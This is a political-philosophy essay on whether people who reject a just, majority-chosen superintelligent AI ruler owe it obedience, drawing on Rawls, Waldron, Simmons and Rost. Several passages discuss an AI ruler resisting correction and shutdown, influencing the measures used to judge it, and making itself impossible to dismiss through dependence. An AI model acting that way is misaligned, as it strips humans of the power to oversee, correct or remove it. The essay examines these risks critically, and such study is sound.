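# Natural duty, rescue and the refusers of superintelligent rule

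## The refuser's case and three questions about it

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey a government's rules because they are its rules. Whether people have such a duty, and where it comes from if they do, is among the oldest questions in political philosophy. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison and stays to drink the hemlock, partly because he thinks that by living so long in Athens he has agreed to its laws. The phrase "political obligation" apparently goes back no further than the lectures T. H. Green gave at Oxford in 1879–80. Since the seventeenth century the most familiar answer has been one that Socrates gave, that people owe obedience because they consented to it. Political philosophers are less inclined to accept this answer, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007, revised 2021), most people who believe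 they must obey the law probably still believe it for this reason.

The hardest case for consent is a person who is asked directly whether she accepts a ruler and says no. Such people are rare in ordinary states, which seldom ask. No superintelligent ruler exists, but suppose that one did, an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution, and that it issued and enforced binding rules for the whole world. Suppose also that it rules justly and effectively, and that before it began, every adult on earth had a vote on whether it should rule. A large majority, say nine in ten, voted yes. These assumptions deliberately favor the ruler. If it were cruel or incompetent, or had seized power, a person who rejected it could point to that, and we could not tell what her refusal counts for by itself.

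A refuser is a competent adult who explicitly declines to accept the ruler's authority. Refusers behave in different ways. The complying refuser pays her taxes and keeps to the building code, but denies that she has any duty to. The withholding refuser gives the ruler no money or work. The withdrawing refuser lives apart, perhaps on a remote farm, and ignores directives about her own life, such as an order to take a medicine that would benefit only her. The obstructing refuser interferes with what the ruler does for everyone else, for example by cutting cables or bribing its human inspectors.

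Writers on AI have approached this question through institutional design. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, specifies a "bounded superintelligent authority", an AI system with a constitutionally limited task such as verifying treaties, under which national and local institutions keep every power they have not delegated. Human institutions can override or dissolve it, and must reauthorize it periodically. Rost finds structural failures even in this design. The case here leaves these limits open. The ruler's mandate may be defined or general (a general one would make it the world government that Rost's specification excludes), humans may or may not be able to override it, and the vote may recur or be final. These differences could affect whether its rule is just, but none of them supplies the missing consent, since a ruler that humans can switch off and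 must re-elect every five years still rules the person who votes no every time.

### Coercion, obedience and obstruction

The refuser's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse, but answering yes to one does not settle the others. The first is whether the ruler may coerce the refuser, that is, use force or threats to make her comply. The second is whether she must obey. The third is whether, if she need not obey, she must still avoid obstructing the ruler's work.

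Suppose a port doctor locks up a traveler for ten days because all the evidence suggests that she carries a deadly fever. The traveler had the disease years ago and knows she is immune, but cannot prove it. The doctor does nothing wrong in locking the door. Yet if a guard leaves it open and the traveler walks out, endangering nobody, it is far from obvious that she has failed in any duty. It seems that the doctor may coerce her even though she has no duty to obey. Philosophers disagree over whether a state can likewise be permitted to coerce people who have no duty to obey it. On what *Farewell to Political Obligation* calls the traditional view, a legitimate state's subjects necessarily have a general duty to obey it. The article defends a permissive view, which holds that the state's moral standing does not depend on such a duty.

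The reverse can happen too. A hiker promises her guide that she will follow his directions on the mountain. If he tells her to turn back, she ought to do so even if she thinks the ridge is safe, but he may not tie her up and carry her down if she refuses.

Jeremy Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, uses a real case to illustrate a duty not to obstruct where there is no duty to obey. In July 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing one activist. Greenpeace was using the ship to harass French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The New Zealand police caught the agents directly responsible, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter. French officials were unhelpful to the investigation, and many people believe that they urged the agents to lie in court. After the convictions, France persuaded the British and American governments to put economic pressure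 on New Zealand to release the agents.

The bombing would have been wrong whatever laws New Zealand had. Waldron is interested in what the officials in Paris did afterwards. They lived and worked in France and owed New Zealand's laws no obedience in their ordinary affairs, but it still seems wrong of them to have undermined a fair system of criminal justice. They had made no promise that would explain this. Waldron concedes in a note that the French police had probably benefited from New Zealand's cooperation in the past, so the officials might have failed to reciprocate. His second example rules out that explanation. A rich playboy bribes the judges of a foreign country, for fun, to return false verdicts in cases that have nothing to do with him. Waldron concludes that everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions, including those they do not live under.

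The obstructing refuser may be in the wrong even if she owes the ruler no obedience. The complying refuser raises almost only the question of obedience, because she leaves the ruler nothing to compel. The ruler must have a justification for taking what the withholding refuser will not give, and other people's needs may provide one. Force is harder to justify against the withdrawing refuser when the directive she ignores concerns only her.

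### What obedience adds to doing the right thing

The hiker ought to turn back because the guide said so, whatever the merits of turning back. Duties of this kind are content-independent, meaning that a rule binds because the ruler issued it, not because of what it contains. Most philosophers understand political obligation this way. People ought to do much of what a decent legal system requires even if no law requires it; murder, for example, would be wrong without a statute. But laws also forbid otherwise innocent conduct, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes that only a political obligation could make compliance with those laws a moral duty.

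The distinction is easy to miss with a superintelligent ruler, because so many of its directives would be right on the merits. A farmer who plants on the day the ruler names may be treating it as she would a very good almanac. She is then relying on its expertise, which does not by itself give it a right to her obedience. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls inferring that right from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". The complying refuser does not make this mistake. She may agree with every rule the ruler has issued and still deny that its issuing them gave her a new reason to act.

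Even a genuine political obligation would not be absolute. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a binding law excludes some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, while his critics treat the law as one weighty reason among others. On both accounts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, other reasons can still override the obligation. George Klosko, a defender of political obligation, would drop content-independence from the concept. That would make the duty easier to establish, but it would also concede much of the complying refuser's argument.

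### "Legitimacy"

Two of the philosophers who matter most to the refuser's case mean different things by "legitimacy". Waldron calls an organization legitimate when there is good reason to recognize it, rather than a rival, as the one to do justice in a territory. Only one organization at a time can be legitimate in this sense, and "singled out" is a better term for it. Christopher Heath Wellman, an American political philosopher, calls a state legitimate when it is morally permitted to coerce the people it governs. On the traditional view, legitimacy also brings a duty to obey.

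"Legitimate" can mean that the majority chose the ruler, that the ruler may use force, or that people must obey it. Someone who confuses these meanings might argue that the ruler is legitimate because the majority chose it, and that it may therefore use force and must be obeyed. This argument switches between the meanings without giving any reason to think that a ruler with the first property has either of the others.

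### Why the vote does not bind someone who said no

The nine in ten who voted yes may have bound themselves, but their vote does not bind the tenth. "One cannot be voted into a social contract," as Waldron puts it, because consent in that tradition works like a promise, and other people cannot make my promises for me. Majorities do bind minorities in clubs and parliaments, but there the minority has usually joined first. In John Locke's version of the contract, people first agree to form a political society and then establish a government. A majority might choose the government for everyone who took the first step, but the refuser never took it. Waldron treats majority support as one way of singling out an institution, but on his account the duty to obey has to come from something else.

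A refuser who voted against the ruler does not seem to have consented to its rule by voting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong form of democratic consent theory on which she did, because anyone who takes part in an election, knowing what it is for, consents to the procedure and therefore to the result, win or lose. But the ruler would have governed her even if she had stayed at home, so her ballot was an attempt to prevent the outcome and is poor evidence that she accepted it. She could also have announced beforehand that she would not treat the result as binding. And the theory does not apply to refusers who did not vote.

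The other forms of consent also fail. The refuser has declined to give actual consent. Tacit consent, which Locke found in a person's mere presence within a territory, requires that she know what her conduct signifies and be able to withhold consent without too much hardship. Her explicit refusal cancels anything her staying might have signified. David Hume compared the resident of an ordinary state to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. Under a worldwide ruler, the refuser has nowhere else to go. Hypothetical consent is what she would have agreed to if asked under suitable conditions. Waldron grants that this can make an intrusion permissible, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim based on the surgeon's best guess about what he would have wanted. But the guess puts the patient under no obligation, and it stands in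 for an answer he is unable to give, whereas the refuser has already given hers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two attempts to repair consent theory that bear directly on the refuser's case. Harry Beran accepts that only express consent counts and asks states to set up formal procedures for giving or withholding it. Those who withhold it could emigrate, secede, or move to a territory that the state reserves for dissenters. Under a worldwide ruler the refuser could not emigrate, but the other options would still let her refusal stand. Estlund suggests that refusal may be void when it is wrong to refuse, just as consent is void when it is wrong to give it, as when someone agrees to become a slave. If so, and if the ruler does work that morality requires, she would be as bound as if she had consented. Gopal Sreenivasan objects that whatever makes it wrong to refuse may be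 enough to create the duty by itself, in which case consent does not help explain the duty.

### Acquired obligation and natural duty

People can take on obligations without making a promise. According to the principle of fair play, those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe the other participants a fair share of its burdens. Could a refuser say no and still owe something for the water she drinks? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases. In the first, from Robert Nozick, neighbors set up a public address system and expect each resident to spend a day entertaining the others. Someone who has merely overheard the broadcasts owes them nothing. In the second, the neighborhood votes to dig a well because the tap water is polluted. One resident refuses to take part but starts drawing water two weeks after the well is finished. He owes his share because he has gone out of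 his way to accept the benefit.

A refuser who uses the ruler's hospitals may be in his position. But most of what a government provides, such as public order and defense, reaches people whether they accept it or not, and a refuser who withdraws may accept nothing else. Klosko replies that receiving a benefit is enough when everybody needs it, as with physical security. A. John Simmons, a well-known critic of theories of political obligation, answers that this is no longer an argument from fair play, because it relies on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods. Membership in a political community may also create obligations, just as belonging to a family gives people duties they never chose. But at least in John Horton's version of this view, members must identify with their political community and acknowledge its authority, and a refuser does neither.

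Waldron sorts the possible grounds for a duty to obey by whether they depend on something the person has done. In theories of consent and fair play, she acquires the obligation through something she has said or benefits she has willingly taken. A natural duty is a moral requirement that binds people whatever they have promised, accepted or joined. Nobody escapes the duty not to injure strangers by rejecting it, and if a duty of this sort supports the ruler, the refuser cannot escape it by refusing either.

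Two natural duties are serious candidates for grounding a duty to obey. John Rawls held that everyone must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. He was untroubled by the failure of consent because he thought this natural duty generally requires most citizens of a reasonably just society to obey its laws, even though they have not taken on a general obligation to do so. Wellman starts from the duty to rescue others from serious peril. He uses it first to justify the state's coercion and only afterwards, with help from fair play, to argue for obedience.

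## Rawls's natural duty and whether superintelligent rule could be just

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) gives the natural duty of justice two parts. People have a duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us", and a duty to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". The duty to comply is the problem for the refuser, because if the ruler's order is just and applies to her, she must do her part in it even though she refused. What "applies" means is a separate difficulty. The duty to establish new institutions would have mattered before the ruler existed, and it matters again if the ruler's order is unjust and people could build a better one.

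Only the duty to help establish just institutions is limited by how much we would have to sacrifice. Read literally, Rawls's account lets a citizen decline to help found a just state if doing so would ruin her, but requires her to comply with an existing one even if compliance ruins her. George Klosko doubts this difference, and Rawls's treatment of the other natural duties partly supports him. Rawls says we must help a person in need only if we can do it without excessive risk or loss, and that having to make a considerable sacrifice releases us even from a duty to bring about a great good. The duties not to injure people and not to be cruel have no such exemption. Whether the duty to comply should have one therefore depends largely on whether complying with an institution is more like helping people or more like not injuring them.

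Complying with a just institution seems to be sometimes refraining from harm and sometimes giving aid. An obstructing refuser who left the ruler's cables alone would be refraining from harm. A withholding refuser who gave up a third of her income for other people's hospitals would be giving aid, and it is hard to see why a duty to give aid through an institution should have no limit when the duty to give it directly has one. A defender of Rawls could answer that a just tax already takes account of what people can afford. This answer works well enough for taxes but less well for a fair lottery that sends a few people to contain a reactor leak, since the lottery may be just and still demand an enormous sacrifice from the people it picks. Rawls can still say that the duty holds only other things equal, so that weightier considerations may defeat it. But then the refuser can appeal to the sacrifice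 demanded of her after all, and the lack of a stated limit on the duty makes less difference than it first appears to.

### Why the duty needs no promise

Rawls tests moral principles by asking what people would agree to if they had to settle the terms of their society without knowing their own place in it, including their class, talents and religion. He calls this imagined situation the original position. The people in it first choose two principles for institutions. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the people who have least and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The first principle takes strict priority, so a society may not reduce basic liberties to increase its wealth.

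The parties then choose principles for individuals, which have to fit the two principles they have already chosen. If they told individuals to maximize total satisfaction, a legislator would have to vote both for the statute that best fits the two principles and for the one that produces the most satisfaction, and these might differ. It is simpler to require people to support whatever institutions satisfy the two principles.

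The refuser would like this duty to bind only people who have promised to comply or have accepted the institution's benefits. Rawls admits that this condition looks more faithful to the idea of a contract, but he thinks the parties would gain nothing by adding it. Its purpose would be to protect liberty, and the first principle already guarantees everyone the full set of equal liberties.

The condition would also make just institutions less stable. A taxpayer enjoys public goods whether or not she pays for them, and only a tiny part of her payment comes back to her, so she has a selfish reason to shirk. Even people who do not mind paying may stop if they suspect that their neighbors have stopped. Rawls compares this to disarmament agreements, where mutual fear can trap even just people in permanent hostility. If only those who had accepted the state's benefits had to comply, citizens would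 wonder who had accepted them, and what it means to accept benefits from a system they were born into. They would trust each other less, and the state might need more force to keep its institutions stable. The parties avoid this by choosing a duty that binds everyone.

Rawls uses the imagined agreement to find out which moral principles are sound. This differs from a hypothetical consent argument, which would depend on what the refuser would have said about the ruler. Once we have the principles, according to Rawls, we can forget about the original position and apply them as we would any others.

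The argument from stability is weaker when the ruler is superintelligent, but it probably survives. Such a ruler could presumably detect almost every evasion and make up almost any shortfall, so people would have less need to rely on their neighbors' sense of duty. But Rawls's parties choose principles that are to hold in all circumstances, and they would probably prefer a society that relies on people's sense of justice to one that relies on surveillance, even if the surveillance works.

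The claim that the refuser gains nothing from a consent condition is more vulnerable. It holds only if the ruler's order already guarantees her equal liberties, which for Rawls include political liberty. If the order gives her no say in its laws, a consent condition would protect her from a duty to obey a government in which she has no part. The case for a duty without consent therefore depends on how the order distributes power.

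### Good results and shared power

So far we have assumed that the ruler governs justly, which is easiest to grant about its results. Suppose that nobody starves, courts convict only the guilty, and the poorest people do as well as any arrangement could make them. Rawls's principles also cover who gets to decide. Waldron notes that a fair way of deciding doesn't guarantee just results, because people disagree in good faith about justice and may have to put up with policies they think unjust, such as a bad tax law, when a fair political system produces them. The worry about a superintelligent ruler is that the distribution of power is unfair even if every law is good.

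Rawls's principle of equal participation applies equal liberty to lawmaking. It gives all citizens an equal right to take part in the process that establishes the laws they must obey, and to determine its outcome. Representative democracies roughly satisfy this, since each adult has one vote and may stand for office. Each adult also had a single vote on whether the superintelligence should rule, but if it then makes all the laws by itself, nobody has any share in making them. Having no share does not count as equal participation just because everyone is in the same position, since the subjects of an absolute monarch would then have equal participation too.

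Rawls accepts that political equality can sometimes be compromised. He considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and he compares the state to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive as much as they do. Rawls thinks that, to the extent the comparison holds, unequal voting might be just if it can be justified to those with fewer votes. This is probably the book's best support for superintelligent rule. But everyone keeps a vote under Mill's scheme, and a ship's passengers have normally chosen their destination.

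The distribution of power also affects the obligations of the people who said yes. Rawls holds that nobody can have an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government", even by consenting to one, because consent creates obligations only when institutions are reasonably just. A ruler that makes every law alone is certainly autocratic, though it may not be arbitrary if it follows its own published laws. If that makes its rule more unjust than Rawls would tolerate, the nine in ten who voted for it are not bound by their consent and have no more obligation to it than the refuser does.

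In *The Law of Peoples*, which concerns relations between societies, Rawls (1999) sorts societies into five types. A regime of roughly this kind falls under the type he calls a benevolent absolutism. Such a society honors human rights but denies its members "a meaningful role in making political decisions", so Rawls does not count it as well-ordered. He does count "decent" societies as well-ordered, though they are not liberal democracies. Their citizens play a substantial role in political decisions, perhaps through associations and groups. His invented example is Kazanistan, a Muslim country whose government has a system for consulting its people.

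A superintelligent ruler that seriously consulted people might qualify as decent even without an elected legislature, but one that merely looked after them, however well, would be a benevolent absolutism. Rawls drew these distinctions to work out how peoples should treat each other, and they do not by themselves determine whether a subject should obey. But Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, points out that Rawls thinks the law of a decent society imposes genuine moral duties on its members. Rawls refers to the legal philosopher Philip Soper for these duties rather than deriving them from the natural duty of justice. A ruler that consulted people might therefore have some claim to obedience even if it were not fully just.

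### Reasons that people can follow

In his later work, Rawls added a requirement about how a state justifies its power, which he calls the liberal principle of legitimacy. When a state settles constitutional essentials or basic questions of justice, it must use its power in a way that every citizen could reasonably accept "in the light of their common human reason" (*Political Liberalism*, quoted in Song 2012, *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy*). This test of public justification gives "legitimacy" a third meaning, besides Waldron's and Wellman's.

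Rawls worries here that officials might satisfy themselves that they are acting properly without satisfying the people they govern. As Song reads him, a just regime can still fail the test, because citizens must actually be able to endorse its principles from within their own outlooks. Only reasonable outlooks count, so a refuser who wants to enslave her neighbors cannot make the ruler fail the test by withholding her endorsement. A refuser who thinks that humans should govern themselves holds a reasonable view, and on Song's interpretation her rejection carries weight that it would not have if the test were purely hypothetical. Her rejection still need not be a veto, because the test is whether the constitution gives her grounds she could accept, and people often accept a constitution while voting against the government.

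A superintelligent ruler could make public justification harder than it has ever been. Riker (2007), in *Law and Legitimacy*, contrasts the liberal demand for shared reasons with ancient and medieval theories, such as that of Plato's *Republic*, on which it was enough for a privileged few to know what was good for human beings. A superintelligent ruler would be in the position of Plato's philosophers, except that its claim to know better might be true.

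Riker follows Rawls in explaining why thoughtful and sincere people disagree about the good life and about politics. One reason is that the evidence is complex. A superintelligent system might help with that, and its greater knowledge would settle some disputes. Another reason is that people weigh values differently, partly because they have lived different lives. Even a ruler that knew the right weights would have to justify them to people who disagreed.

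Rost makes the most direct attempt to apply this requirement to a superintelligent authority, and distinguishes two ways its reasoning could be inaccessible to people. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the tools or permission to inspect it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limits. COMPAS's developer had kept its workings a trade secret, although the program was a fairly simple statistical model that people could have understood. Better inspection methods may remedy opacity in AI systems too.

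Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could inspect every step and still not follow it. Rost argues that such reasoning would defeat public justification, since citizens cannot judge whether reasons are acceptable if they cannot understand them. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. Rost also expects that the ruler's reasoning would normally be incomprehensible. If the ruler governs better because it can think in ways that humans cannot, limiting it to arguments they can follow would remove its advantage.

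This last step is doubtful. A solution can be very hard to find but easy to check. A ruler might discover by incomprehensible means that a certain bridge will fail in the next flood, and then show engineers the crack. Rawls asks citizens to endorse the justification for a use of power, which need not retrace how the ruler reached the decision. His principle is also limited to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so it does not require every citizen to understand every decision about bridges. Rost's objection is much stronger where the decision concerns fundamental matters and no checkable reasons are available, as when a ruler abolishes jury trials and can say only that the consequences will be better. Rost acknowledges that if the problem turned out to be opacity after all, progress in engineering could solve it.

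A person can also understand a rule without understanding the reasons for it. Walton argues that people cannot obey laws they cannot know about, so officials must publish laws that are clear, consistent and reasonably settled. A ruler whose thinking is beyond us could do this better than any parliament, and the refuser would then know exactly what she had to do, though she might have no idea why.

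Her complaint could be about respect. Rawls includes mutual respect among the natural duties, and it involves being prepared to give people reasons when we materially affect their interests. The reasons have to help them accept the limits on their conduct. A ruler that told her only that she would not understand would fail in this duty, even if it was right.

### Expertise, equality and domination

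Governing best does not by itself entitle anyone to govern, and a ruler's supporters who argue that it does commit what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Rost notes that another philosopher, Daniel Viehoff, rejects the same inference without doubting expertise itself. The Wisconsin court seems to have observed this distinction between expertise and authority, since it let COMPAS inform sentences but not determine them.

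Estlund's point does not refute the natural duty argument, because Rawls claims that we must support just institutions, not that experts may command us. But Estlund's point does mean that evidence of the ruler's competence cannot by itself establish the argument's premise that the ruler's institution is just. Somebody also has to show that the ruler's position is fair.

Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, which Rost reports as the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. Suppose the ruler allocates water among a hundred valleys. It gives everyone's needs the same weight, but because of soil, disease and the next decade's rainfall, one valley gets half as much as its neighbor. If the people there cannot tell this from favoritism, the ruler fails Christiano's standard even though it treats them as equals. It could sometimes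 avoid this by choosing a cruder rule that everyone can verify, such as an equal ration for each person. This would waste some water, but perhaps a just ruler would accept that.

The philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with a different kind of inequality. He holds that people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. The familiar example is a slave with a kind master. Rost argues that a permanent gap in capability would leave people unfree in this sense under any institutional design, because the usual remedies work by giving people the means to oppose whoever is in charge. Replacing officials or narrowing their mandate does not help if humans cannot effectively oppose the ruler at all.

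Rost concludes that the problems of public justification and domination need new theory, whereas better design may solve others, such as a mandate that keeps growing. But Pettit's ideal of non-domination is not one of Rawls's two principles, so domination does not automatically make an institution unjust in the sense relevant to the natural duty. Domination matters to Rawls's argument mostly because equal liberties are insecure if one party could remove them and nobody could stop it.

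### Central banks, recall votes and track records

Democracies already let unelected officials make important decisions. A central bank sets interest rates because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election, and most of us do not think this makes the constitution unjust. Rost distinguishes this from delegation to a superintelligent ruler because legislators, with the help of staff economists, can see whether the bank meets its inflation target, question its governors and decline to reappoint them, even if the bank explains itself badly. These checks would all weaken under a far more capable ruler, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the ruler's performance.

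The comparison with a central bank shows that equal participation is compatible with unequal influence over particular decisions. This depends on whether citizens keep equal control over the delegation, and whether it is narrow enough for them to control. A ruler that only sets interest rates might meet both conditions. But the central bank is a poor precedent for a ruler with a general mandate, because citizens would have delegated nearly everything they could.

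The obvious safeguard is to let people dismiss the ruler at the next vote, which makes its power look more like a loan. Rome sometimes appointed a dictator in emergencies, for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had not.

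A superintelligent ruler would have to be what AI researchers call corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has incentives to resist. Rost finds no demonstrated way to guarantee this in a system capable of resisting, but leaves open that such a system might choose to be corrigible for its own reasons, such as keeping people's trust. That would be welcome, but people's power to overrule the ruler would then depend on the ruler's own good judgment.

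Supporters can also appeal to results. On Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. They need not understand its reasoning if they can assess its record. Rost considers this the most promising route for AI governance, but objects that a superintelligent ruler would change the world so much that we could hardly tell what would have happened without it. The ruler could also influence the measures we use to judge it, and may be the only one able to tell whether they still capture what we care about.

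Rost's objection seems too strong for the largest and simplest results. People can notice that children have stopped dying of malaria without a sophisticated index. They would find it much harder to tell whether another arrangement could have achieved the same with fewer restrictions, which a refuser might want to know. An excellent record also doesn't settle whether a superintelligence's power over people is just, unless one already believes that justice in government requires only good results.

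Some people do believe this, and they may suspect that Rost has chosen standards that a superintelligent ruler is bound to fail. Rost answers that existing institutions fare differently under the same standards, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and algorithmic sentencing partly failing on legitimacy. This shows that the standards distinguish between cases but not that they are the right ones, and someone who cares only about results will want an argument for that.

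### How much justice the duty needs

Perhaps the ruler does not need to be perfectly just. Rawls's duty covers a society that is "just, or as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances", and no existing state would qualify without some such allowance. Rawls says little about how large the allowance is, though Walton finds a few limits in his work. The duty does not cover institutions that serve narrow class interests or permanently deprive a minority of its basic liberties. Walton considers whether Rawls's later test of public justification, or the lower standard of decency, could set the threshold, but finds that Rawls never clearly adopts either or explains why the threshold should be where it is.

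Walton proposes his own standard, on which institutions are just enough if, in the circumstances, keeping them is more likely to promote justice than replacing them with others or with none. Suppose that dismissing the ruler would bring back wars, famine and a dozen dictatorships. Keeping it might then be more likely to promote justice, even if its hold on power is unfair, and the refuser would have a duty to obey a regime that Rawls might have classed as a benevolent absolutism.

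The result depends on what we compare the ruler with. If the only alternative is the world as it was before, the ruler may easily be the better option, and even political equality might improve for people who had no meaningful vote. The comparison is much less favorable to the ruler if humans could keep it as an adviser and make the laws themselves, or keep it in office with an effective power to dismiss it. Supporters who accept Rawls's priority of liberty also cannot simply add up the benefits. Better hospitals would not make up for the permanent loss of a say in government, though having fewer political prisoners might count in the ruler's favor, since imprisonment for one's opinions is also a loss of liberty.

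The phrase "reasonable to expect" may even count against the ruler. We excuse some injustice in human institutions because legislators are ignorant, biased and short of time. Rawls thinks no political process can guarantee just laws. A superintelligent ruler has fewer of these excuses. If it could teach people to check its work or return some decisions to them without making anyone much worse off, and it does neither, its rule is less just than we could reasonably expect.

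### Justice between unequal powers

Rawls's account of when questions of justice arise gives another reason to doubt that his theory covers the ruler at all. He follows Hume in thinking that they arise only under certain conditions, which he calls the circumstances of justice. People live together, want different things and have moderately scarce resources to share. Their physical and mental powers are also similar enough that no one "can dominate the rest", and the united force of others can block anyone's plans. Neither of these last two conditions would hold for a superintelligent ruler. Rawls thinks that without the circumstances of justice there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for courage in a world without danger.

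It would be odd, however, if the refuser had no duty of justice merely because the ruler was so strong. Natural duties hold between people as equal moral persons, so she owes this duty to her neighbors, not to the ruler. Her neighbors are still roughly her equals, and they still make conflicting claims and need institutions to settle them. If the ruler is one of those institutions, as a court is, the circumstances of justice hold among the people it serves. Great abundance might remove many conflicts over goods, but people would still disagree about religion, children and who should decide.

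This answer assumes that the ruler is an institution and has no claims of its own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle qualify as a person under Rawls's later political conception. It would need the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and they argue that neither requires it to feel anything. They do not think that current systems have these capacities or that future ones will acquire them spontaneously. If engineers built such a system, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would favor recognizing it as a person while rethinking what humans and artificial persons owe each other, partly because the two would have different motives for cooperating.

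If the ruler were a person in this sense, we could no longer treat it simply as machinery for settling claims among humans, because it would have claims of its own and the power to impose them on everybody else. Rawls's account of why cooperation is fair between people who need each other would then not straightforwardly apply. We would still have a duty not to be cruel to people who cannot resist us, and a superintelligent person would presumably have the same duty toward humans. But the duty to support shared institutions would need an argument that does not rely on rough equality, and *A Theory of Justice* does not supply one.

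### Revocable and irrevocable rule

Rawls's duty applies most plausibly to a ruler that people can dismiss in practice. Such a ruler might hold a limited mandate, which citizens must renew every five years by an equal vote after open debate. Citizens would decide together who makes the laws, even if they did not make every law themselves, and they could take the power back. The refuser could campaign against the ruler. Even if she lost every time, she would be no more excluded from power than a person who has never voted for a winning party. If the ruler also gave reasons for its basic laws that she could assess, she would find it hard to deny that the order is about as just as we could expect.

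An irrevocable mandate is much harder to reconcile with Rawls than a revocable one, even if the laws and their effects are the same on the first day. The founding vote gives everyone a political role and then ends it, and people born afterward never have one. They could complain that the first generation gave away their share in government along with its own, and that complaint would stand however good the laws were. By Rawls's standards this is a benevolent absolutism or very close to one. The complying refuser would then be right to deny that the natural duty of justice requires her to obey, unless Walton's comparative standard applies because every available alternative is worse. She might even have a duty to help establish a revocable arrangement, if she could do so without much sacrifice. The argument would help the obstructing refuser less, because cutting the power to a hospital injures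 patients whether or not the government is just.

A mandate can also become irrevocable without any change in the law. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one task after another, by democratic vote each time, because the ruler does each one better. After fifty years, perhaps no human would know how to run a power grid. The five-yearly vote would still take place, but dismissing the ruler would shut down the hospitals within a week, so voters could hardly choose to do it. To keep its mandate revocable, the ruler would have to leave people able to manage without it, which means letting them keep doing some things it could do better.

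## When a just institution applies to someone who rejects it

The refuser can grant that the superintelligent ruler passes every test of justice in Rawls's theory and still deny that she must obey it. Rawls's duty to comply covers only just institutions that "exist and apply to us". A farmer in Peru doesn't have to follow the rulings of Finnish courts, however just they are, and the refuser thinks the ruler has no more authority over her than those courts have over the farmer. To answer her, a defender of the natural duty has to explain what makes an institution apply to someone, without relying on anything she has accepted.

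Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, argues that no explanation of why a just institution applies to someone who rejects it will work. If an institution applies to people merely because its rules claim to cover them, anyone can impose duties on strangers by writing rules. If it applies only to people who have accepted it in some way, their acceptance creates the duty, so the duty is not natural.

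### The Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers

Simmons imagines that some people in Montana found an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers. It circulates papers, creates jobs and pays special unemployment benefits, distributing all of this justly and funding it with philosophers' dues. The Institute then expands eastward, and Simmons receives a letter requesting his dues. The Institute applies to him in a weak sense, because it is for philosophers and he is one. But he thinks he clearly has no duty to pay, writing that "people cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just."

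He then changes the example, because a letter from strangers is not much like a government. Social pressure forces all philosophers to move to a small reservation in Gary, Indiana. There the Institute defends their reputation and begins to enforce its rules, which forbid plagiarism, certain logical fallacies and any discussion of the French philosopher Merleau-Ponty. A squad of "hard-nosed Kantians" punishes offenders. The residents resent this at first but gradually come to think the Institute has a right to punish them. Every child born on the reservation counts as a philosopher unless she expressly gives up the contemplative life and leaves.

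A child born where the Institute enforces its rules follows them and benefits from them. Simmons calls this territorial application, and it is how states apply to most of their citizens. He still finds no duty to comply, because being born somewhere is not something a person does. The Institute applies to her in the strong sense only if she has consented to its rules, held office in it or willingly accepted substantial benefits, and her obligation then comes from what she did. Simmons concludes that Rawls's account seems to work only because it switches between two meanings of "apply", relying on the territorial meaning to include everyone and the strong meaning to explain why anyone is bound.

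The refuser is like the child on the reservation, except that she has nowhere to go if she gives up the contemplative life. She may still owe the ruler something. Simmons rejects the duty to comply, but he accepts that people should support just institutions anywhere, and help to create them, when this is no great inconvenience. It is easier to help an institution that is close by, just as it is easier to help someone in need who lives on our street.

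Simmons also answers Rawls's claim that no consent condition is needed if the duty covers only just institutions. He replies that consent theorists wanted to protect people both from unjust governments and from governments they merely found unsuitable. A duty to comply with any just institution removes the second protection, which is the one the refuser wants.

### Hobbes's cake

Waldron approaches the problem through a related one, which he calls the special allegiance objection. If people have a duty to support an institution because it is just, a New Zealander has as much reason to support just French institutions as just New Zealand ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin complained that such a duty cannot show why Britons have a special duty to Britain's institutions. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, adds that people could not owe full allegiance to every just state,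 since nobody can promise to defend several countries against all enemies or to serve on every jury they are called to. Dworkin considered the reply that Britons simply have more opportunities to help British institutions, but he thought, and Waldron agrees, that it missed the intimacy of Britons' relationship with those institutions.

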